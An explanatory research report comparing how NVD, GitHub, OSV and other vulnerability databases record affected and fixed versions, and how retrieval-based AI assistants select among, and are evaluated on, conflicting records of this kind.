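GitHub's record allows a fairer test, because NVD's comparison uses only CVEs that both have scored. About 81% of their ratings matched in the data up to January 2025. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 10/09/2025* (2025) reports 74%, and by June 2026 the share was 82%. The later samples had 40 CVEs each, so the dip and recovery could easily be chance. These figures show no lasting improvement, at least for GitHub, the largest CNA in the study.

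## How often do they disagree about affected and fixed versions, and why?

NVD listed exactly the right affected versions for 34 of 102 flaws in Java libraries, and GitHub did so for 35 of the 95 it covered. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision*, got these counts by running exploits and reading the code of individual releases. Databases with this many errors are likely to contradict each other often, unless they have copied the same errors, but there seems to be no published count of how often NVD, GitHub and OSV give different fixed versions for the same CVE. The evidence comes from studies that compare the databases with source code, with the reports they cite, or with other databases.

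### How each record states versions

Consider a hypothetical library called parselib. A flaw enters its code in version 2.3.0. The maintainers support two release lines, 2.6 and 2.8, and they fix the flaw in 2.6.9 and 2.8.4. The vulnerable releases are therefore 2.3.0 to 2.6.8 and 2.7.0 to 2.8.3. A correct record would look different in each source:

| Source | How it would state the versions |
|---|---|
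| NVD | Product `example:parselib`, from 2.3.0 up to but excluding 2.6.9, and from 2.7.0 up to but excluding 2.8.4 |
| GitHub | Package `parselib`: `>= 2.3.0, < 2.6.9`, patched in 2.6.9; `>= 2.7.0, < 2.8.4`, patched in 2.8.4 |
| OSV | Package `parselib`: introduced 2.3.0, fixed 2.6.9, introduced 2.7.0, fixed 2.8.4, often with a list of every affected release |
| The maintainers' advisory | Upgrade to 2.6.9 or 2.8.4 |
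| A Linux distribution's advisory | Package 2.6.5-2 is vulnerable; 2.6.5-3 has the fix |

NVD attaches its affected version ranges to a CPE product name and has no separate field for the fixed version, so readers infer it from the upper limit. "Up to but excluding 2.8.4" implies that 2.8.4 has the fix. "Up to and including 2.8.3" gives only the last version known to be vulnerable, so the reader still has to find out which release fixed it.

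GitHub advisories have a field for the patched version, and OSV records have a "fixed" event. Every OSV range also needs an "introduced" event, where 0 means the start of the package's history. A 0 looks the same whether someone traced the flaw to the first release or nobody investigated where it began.

The distribution in the last row still ships parselib 2.6.5. Its staff added the maintainers' patch to that version and changed only the suffix of the version number, from -2 to -3. A reader needs the distribution's own advisory to know what the suffix means.

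### False alarms and missed flaws

Suppose three databases describe the parselib flaw. Record A lists every version before 2.8.4 as affected. Record B gives both release lines correctly. Record C matches B except that it wrongly gives 2.8.3 as the fixed version on the newer line.

| Installed version | True state | Record A | Record B | Record C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2.0 | Safe, older than the flaw | Affected (false alarm) | Not affected | Not affected |
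| 2.6.9 | Safe, has the fix | Affected (false alarm) | Not affected | Not affected |
| 2.8.3 | Vulnerable | Affected | Affected | Not affected (missed flaw) |

Record C is more dangerous than Record A because it makes a vulnerable version look safe, even though it is wrong about only one of the three versions and Record A is wrong about two. Record A can still do harm if it leads a team to move from 2.6.9 to a release line that the team's other software does not support.

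### Why the ranges differ

Ranges like Record A's often arise because nobody knows when the flaw entered the code. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* that a public record usually links to the commit (the code change) that fixed a flaw but not to the one that introduced it. They suggest that NVD's analysts, who typically know only the fixed version, tend to mark everything before it as vulnerable. *The (Un)Reliability of NVD Vulnerable Versions Data* (2013), an early test on Google's Chrome browser, already used the term "stretched-past" errors for entries that list versions older than any vulnerable one. The test could check only 167 of NVD's 539 Chrome entries against the code, so tracing a flaw's origin was impractical for most of them.

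Some records list only the version that someone tested, which leads to missed flaws rather than the false alarms caused by including every earlier version. *Clovery* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found NVD ranges that ended at the version on which a researcher had reproduced the flaw, although later releases were vulnerable too.

Record A also merges two release lines into one. Kim and colleagues report that NVD often fails to account for lines that a project maintains in parallel. If an editor keeps only the higher fixed version, 2.8.4, the record wrongly lists 2.6.9 as affected. If the editor keeps the lower one and writes "before 2.6.9", the record omits every vulnerable release from 2.7.0 to 2.8.3.

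Backports can make a correct range give the wrong answer. Mandl and Mandl note that a fix may reach an older version without any fundamental change to its version number. The distribution's parselib 2.6.5-3 has the fix, but a tool that reads only "2.6.5" will find it inside Record B's range and raise a false alarm. Backports also make ranges go out of date. Kim and colleagues found that projects had often patched some older versions after disclosure, but NVD's range had not changed. Searching each release line for the patch may miss these fixes, because maintainers often have to rewrite a patch to fit older code. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which only about 9% of patches had identical code across release lines.

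Two records can also apply their version ranges to different software. A CPE name often covers a whole product, while developers install individual packages. *Vulnerable Open Source Dependencies* (2018) gives the example of Apache POI, a set of Java packages for reading Office files. If a flaw affects only `poi-ooxml`, NVD assigns it to the entire POI project, so applications that use other POI packages get a false alarm.

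Databases that do name packages can choose different ones. CVE-2021-22118 is a flaw in `spring-web`, part of the Spring framework for Java. Wu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Affected Libraries and Their Ecosystems for Open Source Software Vulnerabilities*, found that the security company Veracode named this package in its database but that three others did not:

- GitHub named `spring-core`, which does not contain or depend on the vulnerable code. An application that used `spring-core` without `spring-web` would have got a false alarm. GitHub corrected the record after the researchers reported it.
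- GitLab, another code-hosting platform, named `spring-webflux`, which depends on `spring-web`.
- Snyk, a security company, named Jenkins, because a Red Hat product includes a copy of Jenkins with the vulnerable package inside.

The same study describes a flaw in the web framework Phoenix, CVE-2017-1000163, that affects a package in npm (for JavaScript) and another in Hex (for Elixir). GitLab listed only the npm package, and GitHub listed only the Hex one.

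Version ranges can misclassify test releases at their boundaries. Under semantic versioning, a common numbering convention, a pre-release such as 2.8.4-rc.1 comes before 2.8.4. If 2.8.4-rc.1 already has the fix, the range "before 2.8.4" wrongly includes it. Similarly, 2.3.0-rc.1 may already contain the flaw but falls outside a range that starts at 2.3.0. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) reports that some tools count pre-releases as part of a range, while others ignore them unless the advisory lists them. Two tools can therefore give different results for the same advisory.

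Pre-release versions are also spelled inconsistently. *Software Vulnerability Analysis Using CPE and CVE* (2017) shows that NIST's own product dictionary listed a beta of the telephone software Asterisk as `1.4.0:beta1`, while NVD's vulnerability data had `1.4.0_beta1`. A program that looks for an exact match between the two names misses the flaw. NVD records can also omit pre-releases. For CVE-2023-50246, a flaw in the data-processing tool jq, NVD listed a single version until Kim and colleagues showed that 1.7-rc1 and 1.7-rc2 were also vulnerable.

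Record C's error can occur when a fix proves incomplete or is left out of the intended release, and nobody updates the record. CVE-2018-19210 is a flaw in the image library LibTIFF. NVD's data indicated that 4.0.9 was vulnerable and 4.0.10 was fixed. Kim and colleagues found that 4.0.10 did not contain the patch, and they triggered the flaw in it with a known exploit. Users who followed the record would have installed another vulnerable version. Nobody seems to have counted how many records become outdated after an incomplete fix, but NIST's decision in April 2026 to stop re-analysing every edited CVE makes such cases more likely.

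### One CVE in five databases

In 2024, five databases gave four different ranges for CVE-2021-43795, a flaw in Armeria, a Java framework for web services. Wu, Wang and colleagues traced the flaw to a commit first released in 1.12.0 and found the fix in 1.13.4. The table applies each database's range to one safe version and one vulnerable version:

| Database | Affected range in 2024 | 1.11.0 (safe) | 1.13.3 (vulnerable) |
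|---|---|---|---|
| NVD | 0.4.0 to 1.13.3 | False alarm | Correct |
| GitHub | 1.12.0 to 1.13.3 | Correct | Correct |
| GitLab | 1.12.0 to 1.13.3 | Correct | Correct |
| Veracode | 0.71.0 to 1.13.3 | False alarm | Correct |
| Snyk | First release to 1.12.0 | False alarm | Missed flaw |

Four of the five agree on the last affected version, so a user looking only for the fix would get 1.13.4 from any of the four. They disagree mostly about the first affected version, which is hard to find because the fixing commit changed several parts of the program, including one unrelated to the flaw. V-SZZ, a program that finds where a flaw began by tracing changed lines back through a project's history, followed the unrelated part and wrongly dated the flaw to 0.69.0.

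### How often the version lists are wrong

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of NVD's entries with the text they summarise, in *Towards the Detection of Inconsistencies in Public Security Vulnerability Reports*. They wrote software to extract product names and versions from free text and ran it on 78,296 CVEs and 70,569 vulnerability reports from the previous 20 years. Only 59.82% of the CVE summaries and reports strictly matched NVD's entries, and the mismatch grew over time. NVD listed too many versions in some cases and too few in others.

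This kind of mismatch doesn't show which side is wrong. A report may name only the version its writer tested, while NVD correctly gives a longer range. In addition, about 6% of what the software extracted was wrong. Later researchers therefore compared the databases with the code.

For Java, Wu, Wang and colleagues built a reference set of 102 CVEs in 79 libraries, which took 800 hours of work. They then counted the errors in five databases, version by version:

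| Database | CVEs compared | Exactly right | Safe versions listed as affected | Affected versions left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVD | 102 | 34 | 1,410 | 937 |
| GitHub | 95 | 35 | 1,777 | 478 |
| GitLab | 93 | 27 | 1,639 | 795 |
| Veracode | 97 | 34 | 596 | 768 |
| Snyk | 97 | 37 | 1,182 | 583 |

GitHub left out 10% of the affected versions, and NVD left out 20%. Of the versions GitHub listed as affected, 30% were safe, compared with 27% for NVD. These totals give more weight to libraries with more releases, and the databases did not cover exactly the same CVEs.

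The researchers also sent corrections to all five databases. By the time the paper came out, GitHub had fixed all 39 records reported to it and GitLab had fixed all 42. NVD had fixed 8 of 52, and the rest were under review. The table may therefore understate how accurate GitHub's records for these CVEs are now, but it is still the best available evidence on how GitHub's version lists compare with NVD's.

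For C and C++, Kim and colleagues wrote a program, Clovery, that follows vulnerable code through a project's history. They compared its results with NVD's ranges for 1,502 CVEs, and four analysts checked which was right. The two agreed on 343 CVEs. In 986 cases (66%), Clovery was right and NVD wrong. Clovery alone was wrong in 87, and both were wrong in the remaining 86. The 986 NVD errors break down as follows, with some CVEs in more than one row:

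| Error in NVD's range | CVEs | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starts too early | 578 | False alarms |
| Starts too late | 325 | Missed flaws |
| Ends too late | 194 | False alarms |
| Ends too early | 357 | Missed flaws |
| Wrong in the middle, mostly because of backports | 184 | Mostly false alarms |

In these counts, NVD ranges that start too late or end too early are almost as common as ranges that start too early or end too late. Many of NVD's errors therefore leave out affected versions, even though it habitually marks all earlier versions as affected.

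The 66% figure is probably too high, though. The analysts worked for the team that built Clovery, and they judged 1,345 of the 1,502 CVEs by reading code. On those CVEs, Clovery had an F1 score of 0.98 and NVD had 0.83. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a source lists safe versions or leaves out affected ones. On the 103 CVEs where the analysts ran an exploit, the gap was smaller, with Clovery at 0.93 and NVD at 0.87. On the remaining 54, where they relied on reports from the project's website or the finder's blog, NVD scored 0.88 and Clovery 0.82.

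Clovery's large lead therefore comes from the cases with the weakest check. But even when the analysts ran exploits, on average about 14% of the versions NVD listed were safe, and it left out about 13% of the vulnerable ones.

Qi and colleagues found that NVD's ranges start too early even more often. They traced recent C and C++ flaws to the commits that introduced them, and compared the first release containing each commit with the start of NVD's range. NVD's range began earlier in 85% of the records. The largest gap was 9,765 days, or almost 27 years. NVD accepted all 16 corrections they submitted, including some for the Linux kernel and the image software ImageMagick.

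In Kim and colleagues' data, by comparison, the 578 early starts amount to 38% of all 1,502 CVEs. The two samples differ, since Qi and colleagues used only recent CVEs for which their own program had found the right commit. The true share is uncertain, but both studies found that early starts are common. Measuring the gap in days also exaggerates the practical harm, since few people still run software from decades ago. The 85% and the 27 years describe only the start of the range, not the end, where the fixed version is.

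### What is known about fixed versions

Most of these studies measure affected versions, which are harder to get right than fixed versions. A range can start at the wrong version and still imply the right fixed version, as NVD's did for Armeria. The share of records with wrong affected versions therefore overstates the share with a wrong fixed version.

The closest available estimate for NVD comes from Kim and colleagues' counts. NVD's range of affected versions ended too early or too late for 551 of the 1,502 CVEs (37%). This estimate covers only C and C++ projects and depends mostly on the analysts' reading of code.

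There seems to be no equivalent figure for differences among NVD, GitHub and OSV. Wu, Wang and colleagues cover NVD and GitHub, but they count affected versions and leave out OSV. Kim and colleagues and Qi and colleagues checked only NVD. *Aspect-level Information Discrepancies across Heterogeneous Vulnerability Reports* (2023) reports conflicting version information among NVD, IBM X-Force, ExploitDB and Openwall, none of which is a package database like GitHub's or OSV's. OSV's ranges often come from GitHub, so the two probably agree most of the time, but it is unknown how often OSV's own conversions change a fixed version.

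### How often databases name different packages

Disagreement about package names is better documented. Wu, Song and colleagues collected records from GitHub, GitLab, Veracode and Snyk and kept the 18,633 vulnerabilities that appeared in at least two of them. On average across the six pairs of databases, the two databases listed different ecosystems, such as npm or Maven, for 39.7% of vulnerabilities. Where they agreed on the ecosystem, they listed different libraries for 26.9%.

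The averages conceal very large differences between pairs:

| Pair | Same ecosystem | Same libraries, if the ecosystem matched |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub and GitLab | 98.2% | 87.9% |
| GitHub and Veracode | 70.9% | 67.4% |
| GitHub and Snyk | 63.2% | 78.0% |
| GitLab and Veracode | 70.3% | 64.6% |
| GitLab and Snyk | 50.3% | 71.6% |
| Veracode and Snyk | 8.7% | 69.0% |

Veracode and Snyk account for much of the disagreement about ecosystems. Excluding that pair lowers the average disagreement rate from 39.7% to 29.4%. GitHub and GitLab rarely differ. The study did not include NVD or OSV, so it does not measure how often they differ from GitHub. NVD would be hard to compare anyway because its CPE names do not include an ecosystem.

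The team also worked out the correct packages for a sample of 696 vulnerabilities. About 98% of the libraries GitHub named for npm were correct, but only 63% of those it named for Maven were. All four databases did worst on Maven. Java projects often divide one product into many packages, as Spring and POI do, which probably makes the right one harder to pick.

A range also has to refer to versions that users can install. Wu, Wang and colleagues compared 539 Java libraries on Maven with their source repositories on GitHub and found that 28% of versions appeared in only one of the two. For one library, `spring-integration-zip`, the 21 versions on Maven and the 47 on GitHub had no version number in common. A database that works out affected versions from a source repository can therefore omit releases that developers download from Maven.

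### Can software find the right range?

Programs that trace flaws through source code cannot yet settle most of these disputes. Chen and colleagues tested 12 such programs on 1,128 C and C++ CVEs from nine projects, including 717 from the Linux kernel. The best program, VCCFinder, identified the exact set of affected versions for 44.9% of the CVEs and missed at least one vulnerable version for 31%. Combining five programs by vote raised the share of exact answers to 55%. Most programs did much worse on projects with several release lines, which also cause errors in the databases. The study did not measure error rates for NVD or GitHub.

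Experts find it difficult to identify affected versions. In one study, two annotators, each with eight years of experience in C and C++, labelled every CVE separately and at first disagreed on 134 of them (12%). A third person settled the differences. Some of the errors that other studies attribute to databases may therefore be errors in the researchers' own reference answers.

### Why scanners give different results

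Most organisations compare version ranges using a scanner, a tool that checks a list of installed packages against one or more databases. Mandl and colleagues tested five tools and services in March 2026 and published the results in April. They gave each one the same packages and versions and compared its findings with 1,000 OSV entries, 250 each for Maven, npm, NuGet (.NET) and PyPI (Python).

| Tool or service | OSV entries found, of 1,000 | Findings not in the OSV set | Share of findings in the OSV set |
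|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 961 | 326 | 75% |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 948 | 931 | 50% |
| Dependency-Track | 907 | 322 | 74% |
| Snyk | 902 | 496 | 65% |
| Sonatype OSS Index | 614 | 237 | 72% |

This test measures agreement with OSV, so it cannot show that OSV is wrong. A tool gets a lower score if it correctly leaves out a safe version that OSV lists as affected, and it appears to have raised a false alarm if it finds a real flaw that OSV lacks. The researchers describe the extra findings as false positives only relative to their reference set.

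GitHub's 931 extra findings are surprising, because OSV imports GitHub's advisories and should contain nearly all of them. The reference set may be incomplete. It has exactly 250 entries for each ecosystem, so the researchers probably stopped at a fixed limit and could have left out other OSV entries for the same packages. Some identifiers may also have failed to match. The 1,000 entries cover only 189 distinct CVEs, so a few widely repeated flaws have a large effect on the scores.

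The results also varied by ecosystem. Dependency-Track found all 250 entries for Maven and all 250 for npm, but only 172 for PyPI. OSS Index found 204 for NuGet and 79 for npm.

The list of installed software can cause errors too. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) includes a test for inventories in which a CPE name has a hyphen in place of the version. In CPE, a hyphen means "not applicable", so the scanner has no version to compare with even an accurate range.

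Two scanners with nearly the same score can still miss different flaws. Dependency-Track found 907 of the 1,000 OSV entries and Snyk found 902, but the paper's pairwise counts show that Dependency-Track found 96 entries that Snyk missed, and Snyk found 91 that Dependency-Track missed. So for 187 entries, whether a team saw its version reported as affected depended on which of the two scanners it had installed.

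## Which of the records reaches the assistant?

CVE-2026-37007 is a flaw in the file-writing tool of CrewAI, a framework for building AI agents. The official CVE record links to the commit that fixed the flaw but gives no fixed version. Third-party databases list every version up to 1.10.2rc1 as affected, which implies that any later release is safe. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), a study that compared agent frameworks before and after their security fixes, calls this guidance inaccurate. The study lists 1.11.1 as fixed but does not claim that it was the first fixed release.

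A user who asks an assistant which version fixes the flaw could therefore get no version, a wrong one or 1.11.1, depending on which page the retriever passes to the model.

### From the question to a few passages

Before anyone asks a question, the assistant's software splits its documents into passages and indexes them. A question then goes through up to five steps:

1. The user types it. Developers often give little more than a CVE identifier, a habit that *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (2025) observed on Stack Overflow and Reddit.
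2. Some systems rewrite the question. The one that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tug-of-War within A Decade*, built for CVEs whose records have changed swaps in synonyms to make several related queries.
3. A search scores the passages by keywords, by meaning or by both.
4. In some systems a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together, rescores the best candidates.
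5. The software puts the top few passages into the model's prompt and discards the rest.

A common formula for keyword search is BM25, which Zhou and colleagues use. It adds up a score for each word in the query:

```
Score = IDF × f × (k1 + 1) / (f + k1 × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg))
IDF   = log( (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1 )
```

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and Lavg is the average length. N is the number of passages in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. The constant k1 is typically between 1.2 and 2, and b is usually 0.75.

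Rare words count most. In a collection of 400,000 passages, an identifier found in only four of them has an IDF about 16 times that of a word found in half of them. Keyword search is therefore good at finding passages that mention CVE-2026-37007. But every such passage gets the same IDF for the identifier, so the order among them depends on length, repetition and the other words in the question. With k1 at 1.5, the identifier contributes these amounts:

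| Passage | Length | Mentions of the identifier | Contribution, before multiplying by IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short advisory | Half the average | 1 | 1.29 |
| Long database page | Twice the average | 1 | 0.69 |
| The same long page with the identifier repeated | Twice the average | 3 | 1.33 |

The short advisory scores much higher than the long page, but two more mentions of the identifier on the long page reverse the order. The formula has no term for who published a passage, when they published it or whether it is correct.

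Search by meaning uses an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can match "patched in" with "fixes", which keyword search cannot, but it separates identifiers poorly. Neighbouring CVE numbers often belong to similar flaws in the same product, so the records of CVE-2026-37008 may look like good matches for a question about CVE-2026-37007. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval mixed up similar records, and they gave BM25, a keyword-ranking method, three quarters of the weight in their combined search.

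### Why small differences decide the order

NVD and GitHub's unreviewed advisories reuse the description from the CVE record, so records of the same CVE often share both the identifier and much of their text. A search will score such pages almost equally.

The wording around the version number can then determine which page ranks first. A passage containing "fixed version 2.8.4" matches the question more closely than one containing "up to but excluding 2.8.4", although both imply the same answer. For the CrewAI flaw, this probably favours the inaccurate third-party pages, because the official record has no fixed version for the search to match. A reranker may also score a passage higher if it appears to answer the question.

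Old copies cause a similar problem. According to Zhou and colleagues, more than 30,000 of the roughly 200,000 vulnerabilities from the past decade have been changed or updated. If a collection holds copies of a record from before and after its fixed version was corrected, the two may differ by a single number. BM25 will rank them about equally unless the software removes the old copy or filters by date.

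Some systems try to avoid filling the prompt with near-duplicates. OmniVul, a set of test questions about Linux kernel flaws, uses a method called maximal marginal relevance when it prepares its answers. This method picks the best match first, then scores each remaining passage as follows:

```
Score = w × similarity to the question
        − (1 − w) × highest similarity to a passage already chosen
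```

Suppose w is 0.5 and the software has already picked the NVD record. A GitHub advisory has a similarity of 0.89 to the question and 0.98 to the NVD record, so it scores −0.045. A blog post that matches the question less well (0.70) but differs more from the NVD record (0.50) scores 0.10 and is picked next. The GitHub advisory is passed over because its text is nearly identical to NVD's, even if the main difference between them is which version they list as fixed. These invented numbers show how removing duplicates can also remove a disagreement.

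### What splitting a page removes

Retrieval systems usually have to split long pages, because embeddings work better on short texts and the prompt has limited room. In the Linux distribution's advisory for parselib, for example, the hypothetical library from the previous section, the first half has the distribution's name, the date, the CVE identifier and a description. A table further down lists package 2.6.5-2 as vulnerable and 2.6.5-3 as fixed.

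| Passage after splitting | What it contains | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| First half | Distribution, date, identifier, description | Both version numbers |
| Second half | The version table | Distribution, date, identifier |

A question that includes the CVE identifier will probably retrieve the first half, which doesn't contain the answer. If the second half is retrieved because it mentions parselib, the model gets a fixed version with no indication that it applies only to one distribution's package. Someone who installed parselib from its maintainers would then look for release 2.6.5-3, which the maintainers never published.

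Zhou and colleagues tried to keep all the text about one CVE together. Their software measures how much the meaning changes from one piece of text to the next and splits the text at the largest 10% of changes. It then attaches the CVE identifier to the larger document that each passage came from. This helps the retriever find the right CVE, but every record of that CVE has the same identifier, so the model would also need the publisher's name and the date to tell the records apart.

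Context recall is the share of claims in the reference answer that the retrieved text supports. With GPT-4o mini as the model, it rose from 0.01 in an ordinary system to 0.46 in the new system, still less than half. The new system also changed the search and rewrote the questions, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from better splitting.

### Which designs let the model compare records?

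The choice of sources can settle a conflict before any passage gets a score. The main designs differ as follows:

| Design | Sources available | What happens when records conflict |
|---|---|---|
| ChatNVD | NVD only | The model never receives the other record |
| ProveRAG | NVD, a catalogue of weakness types, and pages that NVD links to | The model can notice if the summaries keep both values |
| OmniVul's merged files | 13 sources, including NVD, Red Hat and Ubuntu | Both values may be in the file, but passage selection can drop one |
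| Direct lookup, as in Favia | A structured report for one CVE | The model gets the report's source and dates, but no second opinion |
| Web search, as in OmniVul's tests | The top five results | Search rank decides which values arrive |

*ChatNVD* (Chopra, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest of these systems. It splits NVD's data into passages and ranks them with TF-IDF, another keyword method that gives rare words more weight. A sample record in the paper, for CVE-2023-0017, shows a problem with relying on one database. The record lists version 7.50 of an SAP product as vulnerable, with a score of 9.8, but doesn't list a fixed version, and it links to an SAP notice tagged "Permissions Required". An assistant that has only this record cannot tell the user which update to install.

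Other systems discard information even earlier. The import code in *Using Retriever Augmented Large Language Models for Attack Graph Generation* (2024) reads only the CNA's part of a CVE record, so it drops any different assessment that another organisation has added. It then uses a model to extract the affected product and versions from the first description in that part. Extracting versions from a description is also unreliable. *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* (2025) reports that a model may misread a version range or mistake a function name for a piece of software, and that some descriptions don't specify the affected versions.

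*ProveRAG* (Fayyazi, Hoyos Trueba and colleagues, 2025) copies the way a security analyst works. It starts at the NVD page, moves to the entry for that type of weakness in a standard catalogue, and then opens the pages that NVD links to. A model summarises each relevant page and then writes an answer from the summaries. The vendor's advisory can therefore reach the model only if NVD links to it. If the vendor and NVD give different fixed versions, the summaries must also include both for the model to see the conflict when it writes the answer.

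*OmniVul* (Kandalam, Duong and colleagues) merges its 13 sources into one file per CVE before anyone asks a question. The sources include Red Hat's and Ubuntu's CVE pages, kernel code changes and mailing lists, but not OSV. The paper uses GitHub for code changes and their messages and doesn't mention its advisories. The merged file can show a model where sources disagree, but OmniVul has only one reference answer per question, even where Ubuntu's fixed package and the kernel project's fixed release are both right.

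A direct lookup avoids the ranking problem. *Favia* (2026), an agent that searches for the commit that fixed a flaw, has a tool that takes a CVE identifier and returns a structured report with the record's source, publication and modification dates, and current status. Splitting a record into chunks can remove any of these details. A similar tool that searched NVD, GitHub, OSV and the vendor's database for the same identifier would give the model every available record with its source attached.

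Open web search covers the most sources but gives the developer the least control over them. Zhou and colleagues warn that it can return outdated or irrelevant pages, and that people can manipulate the rankings. Even if the vendor's page is online and correct, it won't reach the assistant if it ranks sixth and the software keeps only five results.

### What do the accuracy figures measure?

Chopra and colleagues report that ChatNVD's accuracy, which varied by batch of questions, was 92% to 98% with GPT-4o mini, 68% to 92% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 52% to 90% with Llama 3. The 125 questions covered 25 CVEs and asked for the publication date, the description and three severity figures, but not for a fixed version.

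The test also bypassed retrieval. Each prompt contained the full NVD record for the CVE in question, so the scores measure how well a model reads a record it has been given. Some 2024 models struggled even with this. Llama 3 replied that it had no information about CVE-2016-9733, although the record was in its prompt. For long records, accuracy was 70% to 80% when the answer was near the beginning or end, and at most 50% when it was in the middle. Newer models probably read long records better, but the test doesn't measure how often ChatNVD retrieves the right record.

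The expected answers came from the same NVD records. If an assistant gave a Red Hat user Red Hat's score of 7.7 for the runC flaw, this test would mark it wrong because NVD's score is 8.6. The problem would be worse for affected versions. If a test used NVD's lists as its answer key for the Java flaws that Wu, Wang and colleagues checked, an assistant that listed every affected version correctly would score 33%, while one that copied NVD would score 100%.

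Fayyazi and colleagues tested ProveRAG on 482 critical CVEs from 2024. They asked how an attacker could exploit each flaw and how to mitigate it. The mitigation results varied widely with the way the system found and prepared its text:

| Text given to the model | Mitigation answers judged accurate |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Passages from NVD | 29% |
| Passages from NVD and the weakness catalogue | 54% |
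| Passages from both, plus linked pages | 47% |
| Summaries of all these pages | 79% |

Adding the linked pages lowered the score from 54% to 47%, even though those pages include vendor advisories. In the versions that used passages, the model received only the ten best matches, so the linked pages may have pushed out text from the weakness catalogue. The grading also favoured the catalogue, because this comparison used only NVD and the catalogue as evidence. Answers marked as omitting something rose from 162 to 201, while those marked as unsupported fell slightly.

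ProveRAG uses the same model to write answers and to check them against text retrieved from websites. Its mitigation score rose from 80% to 97% when a database from the security company Aqua was added to the sources for both steps. Some of that gain may reflect Aqua's clearer advice, but an answer that repeated a mistake in Aqua's database would also have counted as correct.

A published example shows how loose the grading can be. For CVE-2024-0244, a flaw in Canon devices, the system recommended firmware later than version 03.07 and attributed this advice to Canon. The evaluator marked the answer accurate, but the passage it quoted from Canon only recommends the latest firmware, without giving a version number. The recommendation may well be right, but the quoted passage doesn't support the version number, which is what matters most in a question about fixed versions.

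Kandalam and colleagues asked five models about patched versions, and the models did very badly. They gave the models the affected code and the top five web results for CVEs that the models had already identified correctly. On a scale of 1 to 5, the models scored between 1.55 and 1.83 for patched versions, compared with 3.95 to 4.65 for explaining the root cause. A manual check of 12 CVEs found invented details in four, and some models gave conflicting upgrade advice.

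These scores measure agreement with answers that GPT-4o generated from OmniVul's merged files. Human reviewers gave GPT-4o's patched-version answers an average of 4.96 out of 5 for correctness, but the study treated the retrieved text as correct. The high marks therefore show that GPT-4o copied versions faithfully, but not whether those versions were right or complete. A model that found the correct Ubuntu package could lose points if the reference answer listed an upstream kernel release.

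GPT-4o scored higher on patched versions for 50 less-documented CVEs (2.43) than for the main set (1.84). Fewer competing documents may have made the right version easier to find. More of the reference answers for these CVEs may also have been "Not Found", which a model can match without finding any version.

Zhou and colleagues scored answers against model-written descriptions of how official CVE records changed. Answer correctness rose from 0.28 with ordinary retrieval to 0.83 with their retriever, and to 0.88 when they also trained a model to prefer the updated records. The test rewards a system for using the latest official record, which is often sensible, but it doesn't measure whether the update was correct or whether the vendor's advisory was better.

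The documents given to a model can also contain the answers to the test. *ReVul-CoT* (2025) describes a system that assesses severity using a knowledge base that contains NVD's CVSS ratings. If the flaw under test is in that knowledge base, the model can copy NVD's rating instead of assessing the flaw. To avoid this kind of leak, *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026), an audit of the weakness types in NVD, used CVE records and, where possible, archived copies of the linked pages from before anyone had assigned a weakness type.

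Replacing NVD with another single source would only change whose judgement an assistant must match to score well on the test. *CVE-LLM*, for example, learns from one medical device manufacturer's past assessments. That suits a tool for the manufacturer's own staff, but the assessments may not apply to hospitals that use the same component differently.

Needham, Ulybyshev and Dina (2026), in *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models for Automated Characterization of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, labelled 125 recent CVEs themselves instead of taking the answers from a database. GPT-4o reached an F1 score of up to 0.95 on one category, the method by which an attack causes harm. Labelling which versions are fixed would be slower, because someone would have to check the code or run an exploit on each release line.

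## When conflicting records are in front of it, which does the model believe?

When the retriever passes on two records of the same flaw, one giving 2.8.3 as the fixed version and the other 2.8.4, the model can name one version, name both or decline to answer. No published experiment seems to have given a model real, conflicting records from NVD, vendors, GitHub or OSV and counted which it followed. Most of the evidence comes from tests on other subjects. Models in those tests tended to favor claims from institutions over claims from individuals, but they switched to the less trusted claim when it appeared twice.

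### How to measure a source preference

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used fictional facts and sources in *Whose Facts Win?* so that models could not rely on answers, or opinions about real publishers, learned in training. They took 373 invented people, buildings, products and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, to an equally plausible value, which produced 7,440 conflicting pairs. They also invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users and named individuals to act as the sources.

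Each prompt showed two tables about the same entity, identical except for one value, and asked for that value as a choice between A and B. The researchers ran 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each letter, first without source labels and then with them:

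```
Source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | same tables without sources)
```

P(A) is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B. If a model gives A 50% without labels, and 65% when the labels attribute Table A to a government agency and Table B to a social media user, its preference for the government source on that pair is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the unlabelled probability removes any leaning towards A that is unrelated to the source. The final figure is the average over all pairs.

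The researchers showed every pair in both orders because many of the models strongly favoured one position. If a model nearly always picks the second table, a source label can do little to change its answer. Models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences, so the study may underestimate how much sources matter.

### Institutions beat individuals

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the overall ranking was government, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven models ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual.

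The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. To check whether the models were just favouring larger numbers, Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

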